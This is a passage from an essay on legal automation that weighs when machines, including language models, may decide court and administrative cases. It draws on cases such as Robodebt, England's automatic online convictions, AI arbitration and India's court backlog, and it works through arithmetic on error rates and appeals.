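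Applying a rule can also require evaluation when nobody expected it to. Chesterman recounts a nineteenth-century New York case in which a man poisoned his grandfather. The will and the inheritance statute plainly gave him the estate, and a program that applied only their text would have done the same, but the court refused to let him inherit.

Contested cases probably involve more evaluation than one would expect from the statutes alone because, as Chesterman points out, well-informed people tend to settle disputes whose outcome is clear. This effect is weaker in eviction courts, where a tenant with no defence may still contest the case to delay the eviction.

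### Where a nationality program had to stop

In the 1980s, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. According to Langford, the program led users through a sequence of questions to the correct legal result.

The program can easily apply the Act's opening section, under which a person born in the UK is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or was settled there at the time of the birth. It can prompt the user for the date and place of birth, then for details about the parents, and work out whether the person is a citizen.

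Naturalisation is different because an adult applicant must be "of good character", and a program built from the Act's rules must rely on its user to decide whether the applicant is. Every later step is logic, but the user has already made the important decision. Even then, the minister may grant citizenship "if he thinks fit", so no set of answers obliges the minister to grant it.

The opening section also has a gap. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a citizen or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the baby is wearing a bracelet from a foreign hospital, someone has to decide whether that shows the contrary.

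A language model would not have to stop at any of these points. It could read an applicant's record and declare their character good or bad, with a page of reasons. Software can now continue past the points where the old program asked its user for input, but somebody still has to supply what the statute leaves out there.

### Who may say what "unfit" means

The argument that this somebody must be a person runs as follows:

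1. A standard leaves part of what the law requires unsettled until someone applies it.
2. Whoever applies it with binding force therefore helps to make the norm, at least for the parties.
3. To make norms that the state will enforce is to exercise public authority.
4. Only people, acting on the public's behalf, may hold that authority.
5. So a machine may not apply a standard with binding force.

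If a flat stayed at 14 degrees all winter and no earlier case has dealt with such a temperature, a court that calls the flat unfit has decided how warm this landlord had to keep it. A speed camera involves no comparable decision, because the legislature set the speed limit in advance.

Legal philosophers disagree about the argument's first step, that judges make norms. Joseph Raz, whom Chesterman cites, supported it by comparing judges in unsettled cases to subordinate legislators. Dworkin rejected that view because he thought the law already contained the answer. But he also held that finding the answer is an exercise in political morality, carried out for a community that needs to justify its use of force, and he denied that a computer built by an "electronic magician" could reach it. A follower of Dworkin could therefore deny that judges make norms and still hold that they speak for the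 public.

Critics object that models now apply standards fluently, and in some experiments have applied legal tests more reliably than judges. Defenders of the presumption reply that skill at judging doesn't give someone the authority to judge. A law professor may write a better judgment in the eviction case than the county's judge, but the professor can't order the tenant to leave.

That reply is right about the professor, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. The legislature could make the professor a judge. To rule out the eviction system, a defender of the argument has to show that a legislature cannot give the system authority in the same way, and the fourth step includes this claim without any support.

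*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) finds no such obstacle in the law that governs American agencies. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, but that principle can be as loose as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm needs its goal stated with mathematical precision, so giving it a decision might make government more accountable than giving that decision to an official.

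Coglianese and Lai think the law distrusts delegation to private bodies mainly because those bodies may serve their own interests, and that a program optimising a publicly chosen objective poses no such risk. Their argument assumes that the public has chosen the objective, so it works best where standards matter least. If a legislature states exactly how cold a flat must be, and for how many days, to count as unfit, it has replaced the standard with a rule, and few people would mind a machine applying it. If it leaves "unfit" undefined and gives the case to a language model, nobody has stated the goal precisely. The model's answer then depends on its training, and so on choices made by a company that no voter appointed.

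A legislature could still overrule the model by statute, as it overrules judges, but it would have less information to act on. When 200 judges disagree about 14 degrees, an appeal court can see from their conflicting reasons that the question is open. One system that always gives the same answer may settle the question for the whole state before anybody notices there was a choice.

The authority argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. People with public authority should decide what a standard requires, but they need not decide it again in every case. If appeal judges have held that a week below 16 degrees makes a flat unfit, a machine that applies their ruling to an agreed temperature log is not making a norm. It would be making one if it decided the first case about damp, because there would be no ruling to apply.

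### Payment orders in Germany

German courts have used computers for decades to issue payment orders without anyone evaluating the claim. The creditor fills in a form, and the court's system checks that it is complete and sends the order to the debtor, with a notice that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give a reason. An objection stops the automated process, and either side can then ask for an ordinary trial.

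If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can request an enforcement order. This has the force of a default judgment, so bailiffs can act on it, although the debtor gets another two weeks to contest it.

The procedure performs part of a core judicial function, because it settles what the debtor must pay. Yet it has almost no substantive content. The computer attaches a consequence to the creditor's claim and the debtor's silence, without weighing one side's story against the other's.

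Silence is weak evidence that a debt is real. The debtor may be ill, unable to read German, or no longer opening letters. The German code allows for this danger by barring lenders from using the procedure for consumer loans whose interest rate is more than 12 percentage points above an official base rate. A loan on very harsh terms can be void because it offends good morals, and a system that never examines the claim would not detect this. The code thus excludes debts where evaluation is especially likely to matter, whatever the sum.

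### Convictions without a magistrate

In England and Wales, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* goes further and allows automatic criminal convictions. A prosecutor may offer a defendant the option of pleading guilty online, and accepting the offer convicts her. She then owes a fixed fine, a surcharge, the prosecution's costs and, for some offences, compensation. The option is open only to adults and organisations charged with minor offences that do not carry a prison sentence.

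The provisions have been in force since 7 November 2023, according to the official text of the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, but they apply only to offences that a minister has named in regulations. Both Houses finished considering draft regulations in January 2024, as UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* records. However, the official copy of the draft regulations (2024) carries a notice that the draft "has not yet been made" into law. Until a minister makes the regulations, the provisions cover no offence.

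The draft names three offences: travelling by train without a valid ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing without a licence. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* (2024) calls them straightforward and common enough to automate, with enough past sentences to set a standard penalty. A fact sheet on an earlier bill, *Automatic online convictions and standard statutory penalty*, said that eligible offences should leave the court no significant discretion over the sentence.

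The scheme removes substantive content in three ways. None of the offences requires proof of dishonesty, the guilty plea settles the facts, and the regulations fix the fine. The train passenger would pay a £66 fine plus a 40% surcharge, or £92.40 before costs and compensation.

When a magistrate handles such a case on paper, she takes account of the defendant's income and any mitigating circumstances, whereas the automatic fine is the same for everybody. Kent Law Society objected that the system would not distinguish a passenger who could not afford a ticket from one who chose not to buy one, according to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*. The ministry answered that the process would cover only offences that require no dishonesty. That explains why poverty is irrelevant to the conviction, but not why the fine should be the same regardless of income. The Act also lets the prosecutor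 set the costs and, up to a limit, the compensation, which transfers part of the magistrate's discretion to one of the parties.

The plea may also be less reliable than it looks. In Parallel Parliament's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021), an MP worried that people would plead guilty "just to get it over with", and the minister replied that these were non-recordable offences. In *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure HoL Second Reading* (2022), the legal charity JUSTICE wanted an independent pilot before any wider use, whereas the ministry planned a review within two years with a view to adding offences.

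The Act leaves one evaluative question to people. A magistrates' court may set aside a conviction it considers "unjust". A magistrate sitting alone may do this, but one inclined to refuse must pass the case to a fuller court, where both sides can appear.

Human magistrates have not made the existing procedure reliably careful. Irwin Mitchell's *Thousands of Rail Fare Evasion Cases Quashed in Landmark Ruling* reports that courts later quashed thousands of convictions because rail companies had used the procedure for an offence it did not cover. Whether the procedure applied was a question of law with a single answer, yet in case after case nobody with the power to stop the prosecution did so.

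### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Calculating benefits is one of the oldest uses of legal automation. Langford notes that Norway was automating housing benefit calculations in 1972. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, seemed to be another example. It compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported while on benefits, and billed them for the difference.

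Australian law based many benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but the tax figures covered a whole year. The scheme therefore assumed that people had earned their income evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000. Robodebt would divide this by 26 and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would then appear to have claimed too much and be assigned a debt she didn't owe, even though the division is correct.

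The scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 450,000 people, according to Sheehy and Ng's *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, which draws on the royal commission into the scheme. Some of them lost their housing, and some killed themselves. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) says that the government refunded A$740 million to over 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,900 each.

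Robodebt shows how misleading it can be to call a decision "arithmetic". How much a person earned in a given fortnight is a question of fact on the merits, but the scheme replaced that question with an assumption and left the person to disprove it, often with payslips that were years old. A decision's substantive content therefore includes any question that must be settled before the calculation can begin. Robodebt is poor evidence against an accurate machine, however, because it was highly inaccurate and people had designed the error into it.

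Governments can also change the law to make it easier to automate. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes the rules for Universal Credit, a British benefit that falls as monthly earnings rise. To make automation easy, the rules counted whatever pay arrived within each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend, some people received two salaries in one period and lost much of their benefit. The government defended the rule as a simple way to handle millions of claims, but the Court of Appeal held it irrational in *Johnson* (2020). The computer had applied the rule correctly, so an audit comparing payments with the regulations would have found no error.

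### Procedural rulings that decide the case

Some rulings are procedural in name but require evaluation and discretion, and they can decide who wins. Suppose the neighbour who heard the tenant report the broken heating is in hospital on the day of the hearing, and the tenant asks for a week's delay. If the court refuses, she will have no witness and will probably lose.

Courts decide such requests by weighing the reason for the delay against its cost to the other side, which here is another week without rent. In *Ungar v. Sarafite* (1964), the US Supreme Court said that there are "no mechanical tests" for deciding when a refusal is so arbitrary that it violates due process. Sales cites a British ruling that fair procedure treats people as responsible agents who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them, and refusing a delay can take that chance away.

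Excluding evidence can have the same effect. If the court refuses to look at the tenant's text message because she filed it a day late, she may be left with no proof. If police found the only packet of drugs in an unlawful search, excluding the packet usually ends the prosecution. Congress recognised this in the statute at issue in *Gomez*, which left the final decision on excluding evidence from a criminal trial to a judge.

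As with the core functions, a ruling's effect matters more than its label. The presumption should stay strong if the ruling could realistically change who wins and if making it takes evaluation or discretion. The test is limited to realistic effects because almost any ruling can change a result if enough goes wrong afterwards.

Sheehy and Ng suggest a "Golden Rule" for benefits, under which a system may approve a claim by itself but a human must review every refusal. A court could similarly let software grant extra time and send refusals to a judge. The rule works less well between two parties, since each extension for the tenant is a loss for the landlord, but it would suit requests that both sides accept.

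### Content and impact together

Crossing substantive content with rights impact gives four kinds of decision:

| | Low substantive content | High substantive content |
|---|---|---|
| **Low rights impact** | A fixed fine for fishing without a licence, after a guilty plea | Whether a hairdresser took reasonable care over a £60 haircut |
| **High rights impact** | A prisoner's release date, worked out from the sentence and the days already served | Which parent a child should live with |

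There is clearly almost no presumption in the fishing fine case and a strong one in the custody case. The remaining two cases show whether impact or content alone is enough.

A mistake about a release date can keep someone in a cell for an extra month, but it would be odd to require a judge to do the subtraction by hand. A judge has already chosen the sentence, so a person is answerable for the imprisonment. The prisoner needs a correct figure and a quick way to challenge it. High impact alone is a strong reason for accuracy, but little reason to have a person do the arithmetic. The case for a human decision is stronger if the parties disagree about whether nights under an electronic curfew count as days served, because the court then has to interpret the law.

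The haircut case requires real evaluation, yet many people would accept a machine's answer. The authority argument as stated does not allow this, because its fourth step makes no exception for small sums. A defender who accepts a machine's decision in this case has to weaken that step, perhaps by requiring human authority only over matters of some importance. The case would become more important if the ruling bound every hairdresser in the country, but then its impact would no longer be low.

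These judgments suggest that the two dimensions multiply rather than add. If impact and content are each scored from 0 to 1, the release date might get 0.9 for impact and 0.1 for content, the haircut the reverse, and the custody case 0.9 for both. Adding the scores gives the release date and the haircut 1.0 each, more than half of the custody case's 1.8. Multiplying them gives 0.09 each, against 0.81 for the custody case, which is closer to the reactions above. The scores are invented, and someone who holds the strict authority argument would reject the multiplication.

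If multiplying content by impact is roughly right, mistakes about content matter most where the impact is high. Suppose a decision that looks like arithmetic is given 0.1 for content but deserves 0.5. Correcting the mistake raises the decision's score from 0.01 to 0.05 if its impact is 0.1, but from 0.09 to 0.45 if its impact is 0.9. A state that automates a grave decision because it is "only a calculation" should therefore have someone check the assumptions behind the calculation before sending any notices. In Robodebt, that would have meant asking whether the law allowed the government to estimate people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26.

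## What could rebut the presumption: consent, human appeal and a shortage of judges

The presumption of innocence shows how a legal presumption works. The prosecutor bears the burden of proof, so the defendant goes free if the prosecutor proves nothing. Only evidence of guilt can rebut the presumption, so the prosecutor can't argue that a conviction would deter burglars or save the cost of a longer trial. The evidence must also be strong enough to remove reasonable doubt.

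Other presumptions have different rules about who bears the burden of proof, which reasons count and how strong those reasons must be. In many common-law countries, courts presume that someone is dead after seven years without news, but evidence that she is probably alive is enough to rebut this. Some presumptions allow no rebuttal, so they work as absolute bars. English law, for example, conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, however mature the child is.

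The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, published in June 2026, create a rebuttable presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption (Regulation 16). An official who refuses to allow translation software, for example, would have to record reasons in writing and restrict its use no more than those reasons require. But Regulation 20 forbids reaching any judicial outcome by algorithm alone, and no authority may relax that rule.

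Under a presumption against AI determination, a government that wants to use AI to make a decision must justify doing so. The more the decision affects rights and the more substantive its content, the stronger the government's reasons must be.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation succeeds 99% of the time, because the rule protects the patient's control over her body as well as her health. The surgeon may operate if the patient consents, because she has then exercised that control, or if she arrives unconscious and bleeding, because waiting for her to decide could kill her.

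Likewise, if a court owes the tenant in the eviction example a person who listens to her and answers for the order, a system that halves the errors doesn't provide that person. The county can't rebut the presumption just by pointing to the system's 5% error rate.

The error rate still matters. A shortage of judges is no reason to adopt a system that gets 40% of cases wrong, and few people would knowingly consent to one. A very large difference in accuracy might also be a reason to delegate by itself. If judges got 45% of cases wrong and a machine got 1% wrong, keeping the judges would mean 44 more wrong decisions in every 100 cases. A defender of the presumption who thinks duties can yield to grave harms would have to count those extra errors as a grave harm. She can still hold that some improvements, such as the county's from 10% to 5%, are no reason to delegate.

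### Consenting to an AI arbitrator

Consent can change who may decide a case. In *Peretz*, it allowed a magistrate to oversee jury selection. Private arbitration depends even more on consent, because the parties choose to have someone other than a court decide.

An example is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes, which uses OpenAI's models. Feiner describes the procedure in *All rise for JudgeGPT*. Both sides agree to use the system, then submit their arguments and documents. The system summarises these submissions, lists the claims, builds a timeline and identifies the issues, such as whether there was a valid contract. Each side can then correct anything the system got wrong or left out.

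A human arbitrator receives the summaries with the parties' comments and approves or edits each issue. The system analyses the issues and drafts an award with reasons after the arbitrator has commented. The arbitrator can edit the draft before signing it. Such cases usually take a human arbitrator 60 to 75 days. The association projects that the new process will take 30 to 45 days and cut costs by at least 35%.

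A person officially makes the decision, but some of the saving comes from giving the arbitrator summaries instead of perhaps hundreds of pages. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, doubts that letting the parties correct the summaries protects them much, since people in a dispute seldom agree that a short summary is fair. He also thinks an arbitrator who starts from the machine's summary will find it hard to see the case differently. The association answers that an arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the system as with another human. If arbitrators reject the system's drafts that often in practice, they aren't simply signing them. But the tool was new when the association said this, so the claim needs checking against a record of real reviews.

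Bridget McCormack, who leads the association, does not want to extend the method to criminal cases or to cases that citizens bring against the government. She thinks courts should always resolve those in public.

A harder case is an agreement to accept a machine's decision with no human involved. No English court appears to have ruled on one. Meliniotis thinks the best argument for enforcing such an agreement is that contracts already rely on outside numbers, such as an interest rate tied to the Bank of England's. He replies that the Bank's rate is a fact the contract applies, whereas the machine would choose who wins.

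Meliniotis would enforce a settlement that the parties reach after seeing a machine's decision, but not a promise made in advance to accept whatever it decides. Parties who appoint a human arbitrator also agree in advance to accept an unknown result, but Meliniotis distinguishes that case because the arbitrator is accountable for the award. He argues that the parties cannot waive this accountability or the supervision of the courts.

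Whether he is right depends on whom the requirement protects. If a hearing before a person is for the tenant's benefit, she can presumably decline it, as a patient can decline treatment. But if human judges are part of how citizens govern themselves, other people also have an interest in the requirement, and she can't waive it for them.

### Twenty dollars a month

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, imagines a state that offers people on disability benefits an extra $20 a month. In return, they agree to let it monitor their social media and to let a program stop their benefits, with no appeal, if it finds them fit for work. He thinks courts should refuse to uphold such deals. He argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should still be able to explain their case, have a human decide it, get an explanation and appeal.

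Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), an American state can't avoid due process by defining a benefit as something it may withdraw without explanation. Pasquale thinks it is less clear whether a state could avoid due process through a side deal like the $20 offer.

Pasquale takes two reasons for blocking such deals from the legal scholar Daniel Farber. First, people may not understand what they are giving up, especially if the program is secret or they urgently need the money. Second, a deal can harm people who never made it. Pasquale illustrates this with job applicants who put their grades on their CVs. Once enough applicants do so, employers suspect that the others have something to hide, and nearly everyone has to disclose their grades, a process economists call *unraveling*.

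A clause in a lease could have the same effect. Suppose most tenants in the county agree to let the company's system decide any dispute. A landlord may suspect that an applicant who crosses out the clause expects to fall behind on the rent. An applicant may then accept the clause just to look reliable, which makes the next applicant who refuses look worse.

This is a good argument against putting consent in the lease. It is weaker if the parties choose only once they have a dispute and the county keeps refusals confidential, because nobody could then use a refusal against a tenant looking for a flat. Pasquale would still object that a person must make a decision as grave as ending someone's benefits, whatever the recipient has signed.

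Consent is also doubtful if the human route is very slow. Suppose the system can decide tomorrow but a judge can't hear the case for 18 months. If the county owes people a hearing within three months, it is using its own failure to make the system attractive. A private arbitration service that didn't cause the queue is in a better position, because it only adds an option. The delay may also put pressure on only one party. A landlord who is receiving no rent wants a quick decision, while a tenant who can stay in the flat may be happy to wait. If she has moved out and is suing for her deposit, the pressure is on her instead.

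The county could measure how delay affects consent by offering some litigants, chosen at random, a judge within three months. Suppose 70% choose the system when the wait for a judge is 18 months, but only 20% do when it is three months or less. Most of those who chose the system under the longer wait would then have done so to avoid the delay.

### Does an appeal to a judge cure the first decision?

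A state could instead let the machine decide first and give the losing side a right to go to a judge. England does this for a narrow question. Meliniotis reports that when a defendant in its online money claims service admits a debt but wants time to pay, an algorithm orders the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. The algorithm has little to decide because nobody disputes the debt.

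Appeals in contested cases could make the results less accurate. Suppose the eviction system decides all 2,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A judge decides each appealed case afresh and gets 10% wrong, independently of the system's errors. Let *a* be the share of wrongly defeated litigants who appeal, and *b* the share of rightly defeated litigants who do. The judge corrects 90% of the wrong decisions she sees and reverses 10% of the right ones, so the final number of errors is:

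100 − 90*a* + 190*b*

If one in five wronged litigants and one in five of the others appeal, the errors rise from 100 to 120. If half of the wronged litigants and a tenth of the others appeal, the errors fall from 100 to 74. Appeals reduce the total only if wronged litigants are more than about twice as likely as the others to appeal.

A right to appeal to a human may not help everyone equally. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic and estimated grades for about 175,000 students, partly from statistics. He expects that wealthier families would be better able to challenge such grades, including low grades that were correct. Huq prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and would rather have auditors check the whole system, including whether its errors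 fall mainly on disadvantaged groups.

He also cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which human review of even simple statistical tools tended to add mistakes. But by his own figures, about 85% of fraud accusations at Michigan's unemployment agency were false when the software worked alone (other accounts put it at 93%), compared with 44% when staff worked with it. Human review is therefore more likely to help with software that makes many errors than with the eviction system, which is supposed to make few.

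A defender of the presumption may not mind a few extra errors, because she wants the appeal to provide a human decision. Whether the appeal does so depends heavily on what the reviewing judge sees and how long the judge spends on it. Pasquale contrasts two immigration cases. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an American appeals court accepted a procedure in which a board member had reviewed more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each, without access to the hearing record. An Australian judge held that 43 minutes was too short for a minister to consider two cases with more than 700 pages of material. If the tenant can get only a ten-minute review, it adds very little human judgment to the machine's decision.

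The best version of this cure resembles the German payment order, where a debtor can object without giving reasons, which sends the case towards an ordinary trial. The tenant would have two weeks to ask for a judge, without having to prove that the system had made a mistake. The judge would hear her in person and form a view before seeing the system's decision, and nobody could evict her in the meantime. If she knew about this right and chose not to use it, it's hard to say that the court denied her a hearing. We don't usually think a court wrongs someone who ignores a summons she received and understood.

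But human appeals take judges' time. Hindustan Times' *Lighter appellate load at the top can ease judicial backlog* (2026) argues that routine appeals already crowd out constitutional cases in India's Supreme Court. A country with too few judges for first hearings may also have too few to hear appeals.

### India's fifty-eight million cases

India had 56.4 million pending cases in July 2026, according to government figures (Telangana Today, *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts*, 2026). By mid-November the total had passed 58 million (Mohanty, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, 2026). In the district and subordinate courts alone, 81,275 cases were more than 30 years old (Bar and Bench, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*, 2026).

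For someone who has waited 15 years, a ban on machine decisions may mean no decision within her lifetime rather than a human one. A right to a human judge is supposed to protect her, and it is doubtful that it does when no judge is available to hear her case.

Under the threshold view, a duty holds until keeping it would cause grave enough harm. The county couldn't use the system merely to shorten the wait from four months to three, however many people would benefit, but it might be allowed to if the wait reached ten years. Small harms don't add up to an exception, although they would in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

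Critics find this arbitrary. If the threshold is five years, the system may decide a case with a 61-month wait but not one with a 59-month wait. But laws often set cutoffs like this, such as a voting age. A deeper problem is explaining why the harm of waiting has no weight at 59 months but is decisive at 61. Defenders could say that the state owes people both a human judge and a decision within a reasonable time, and that the second duty becomes more urgent as the wait grows.

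The Indian court's draft allows no such exception. It would let courts use AI for tasks like scheduling, transcription, translation and research, but its ban on decisions by algorithm alone would apply however long the queue is. The ban is not yet law, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November 2026. Another provision may also leave a gap in the ban, because it would let an official skip verifying an AI output after recording a reason in writing. Judges would still have to evaluate any output independently on the merits, but with such a backlog, "no time" could become a common reason for skipping other checks.

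### Other ways to shorten the queue

The state should have to show that milder remedies won't work in time before a shortage of judges can justify machine decisions. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Feiner that the easy way to make the judiciary more efficient is to "appoint more federal judges".

India has plenty of room to appoint more judges. It has 15 per million people (Pankaj, *India Has 15 Judges Per Million People*, 2026). In December 2025, the law minister told parliament that 4,855 of the 25,886 posts in the district and subordinate courts were vacant, the Arunachal Times reported. About 48 million cases were pending there, or nearly 2,300 for each judge in post. Filling every vacancy would have cut that to about 1,850, a real improvement but still a huge caseload. The number of judges has grown since 2019, but more slowly than the number of pending cases,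 according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026).

The vacancies are partly the state's own doing. Naik, in *A decade of judicial vacancies*, finds that 20–29% of district posts stayed empty between 2015 and 2025. S. R. Singh, a retired High Court judge, told Mohanty that officials know years ahead when a High Court judge will retire, but start looking for a replacement only after the judge has left, and then take one to three years. If a shortage always justified automation, a government could justify automating its courts by failing to appoint judges. Yet a litigant who has waited 15 years did not cause the vacancies, and refusing her a decision doesn't punish the officials who did. A reasonable compromise would allow machine decisions only for a fixed period, while the government carries out a published plan to fill the posts.

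The state could also have panels of trained volunteers, instead of professional judges, decide many disputes over unpaid rent. The claim is that a human being must perform core judicial functions, and jurors already perform one of them without legal training. The volunteers might make more mistakes than the machine, but a defender of the presumption has already accepted that accuracy isn't decisive.

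Simpler procedure may reduce delay more than extra judges or machines would. Sharma (2026), in *Justice delayed before justice begins*, argues that in many Indian cases, years pass before the court starts to consider the dispute, as summonses come back undelivered and lawyers ask for more time to file replies. Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices* (2026) similarly argues that extra judges won't reduce delay unless courts change how they schedule cases and control adjournments. A machine that decides cases within an hour would also save almost no time if the tenant waits three years for the landlord's papers. In such courts, automating the delivery of papers and the scheduling of hearings could shorten the queue without raising the question of who decides cases.

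A shortage therefore gives a good reason for machine decisions only where judges' time is the real bottleneck.

### The eviction cases again

With error rates of 10% for the judges and 5% for the system, an absolutist, a defender of the presumption and a results-based critic would probably decide the county's 2,000 cases as follows:

| The county's reason | Absolutist | Defender of the presumption | Results-based critic |
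|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Judges decide | Judges decide | System decides |
| Both sides consent | Judges decide | System decides, if a judge was promptly available | System decides, even without consent |
| The loser can go to a judge | Judges decide | System decides first, but nobody is evicted before a judge hears any objection | System decides, with appeals only if they reduce errors |
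| Too few judges | Judges decide, and the county finds more | System decides some cases for a limited time | System decides |

The defender of the presumption accepts that the system would prevent 100 wrong decisions a year but denies that this is the right kind of reason to rebut the presumption. The absolutist thinks no reason could rebut it.

Suppose the county offers a judge within three months, and both sides consent to the system in 600 cases. The expected errors are 30 in those cases and 140 in the other 1,400, which go to a judge, or 170 in total. The critic objects that this is 70 more errors than if the system decided every case, and that a tenant who insists on a judge doubles her landlord's risk of a wrong decision. The defender replies that the landlord gets a human hearing too. The absolutist would let the parties get an advisory decision from the system and then settle, because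 only their own agreement would bind them.

Suppose the system rules for the landlord in 1,200 cases and 900 of those tenants appeal to a judge, whether or not the system was right. For simplicity, suppose also that no landlord appeals. The judges get 90 of the 900 cases wrong, and the system gets 55 of the remaining 1,100 wrong, for a total of 145 errors. The defender can say that everyone who asked for a judge got one, with fewer errors than the county has now and less than half the hearings. The critic would drop the appeals and get 100 errors. The absolutist still objects to the 300 evictions that no judge considered, since those tenants may not have appealed only because they were ill or frightened.

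*Shortage.* Suppose the county had four judges, each deciding 500 cases a year, and three resign. After two years, 3,000 cases are waiting, which is six years' work for the remaining judge. She decides about 450 cases a year correctly, while the system could decide 1,900 correctly, so the critic would readily delegate cases to the system.

The defender first asks whether the county can borrow judges or train volunteers. If it can't soon enough, she might let the system decide cases for one year but reserve every eviction for the judge. With 1,200 evictions and time for only 500, the judge would still fall 700 cases further behind each year. The defender would then have to choose which tenants the system may evict without the judge. She would probably start with those whose cases depend only on adding up an agreed rent ledger, and leave disputes about whether a flat is "unfit to live in" to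 the judge.

The absolutist would not let a machine order an eviction, even if the wait for a judge grew to ten years. That position protects tenants who want to stay in their homes and harms their landlords, but it does much less for a tenant who has gone to court to get her heating repaired.
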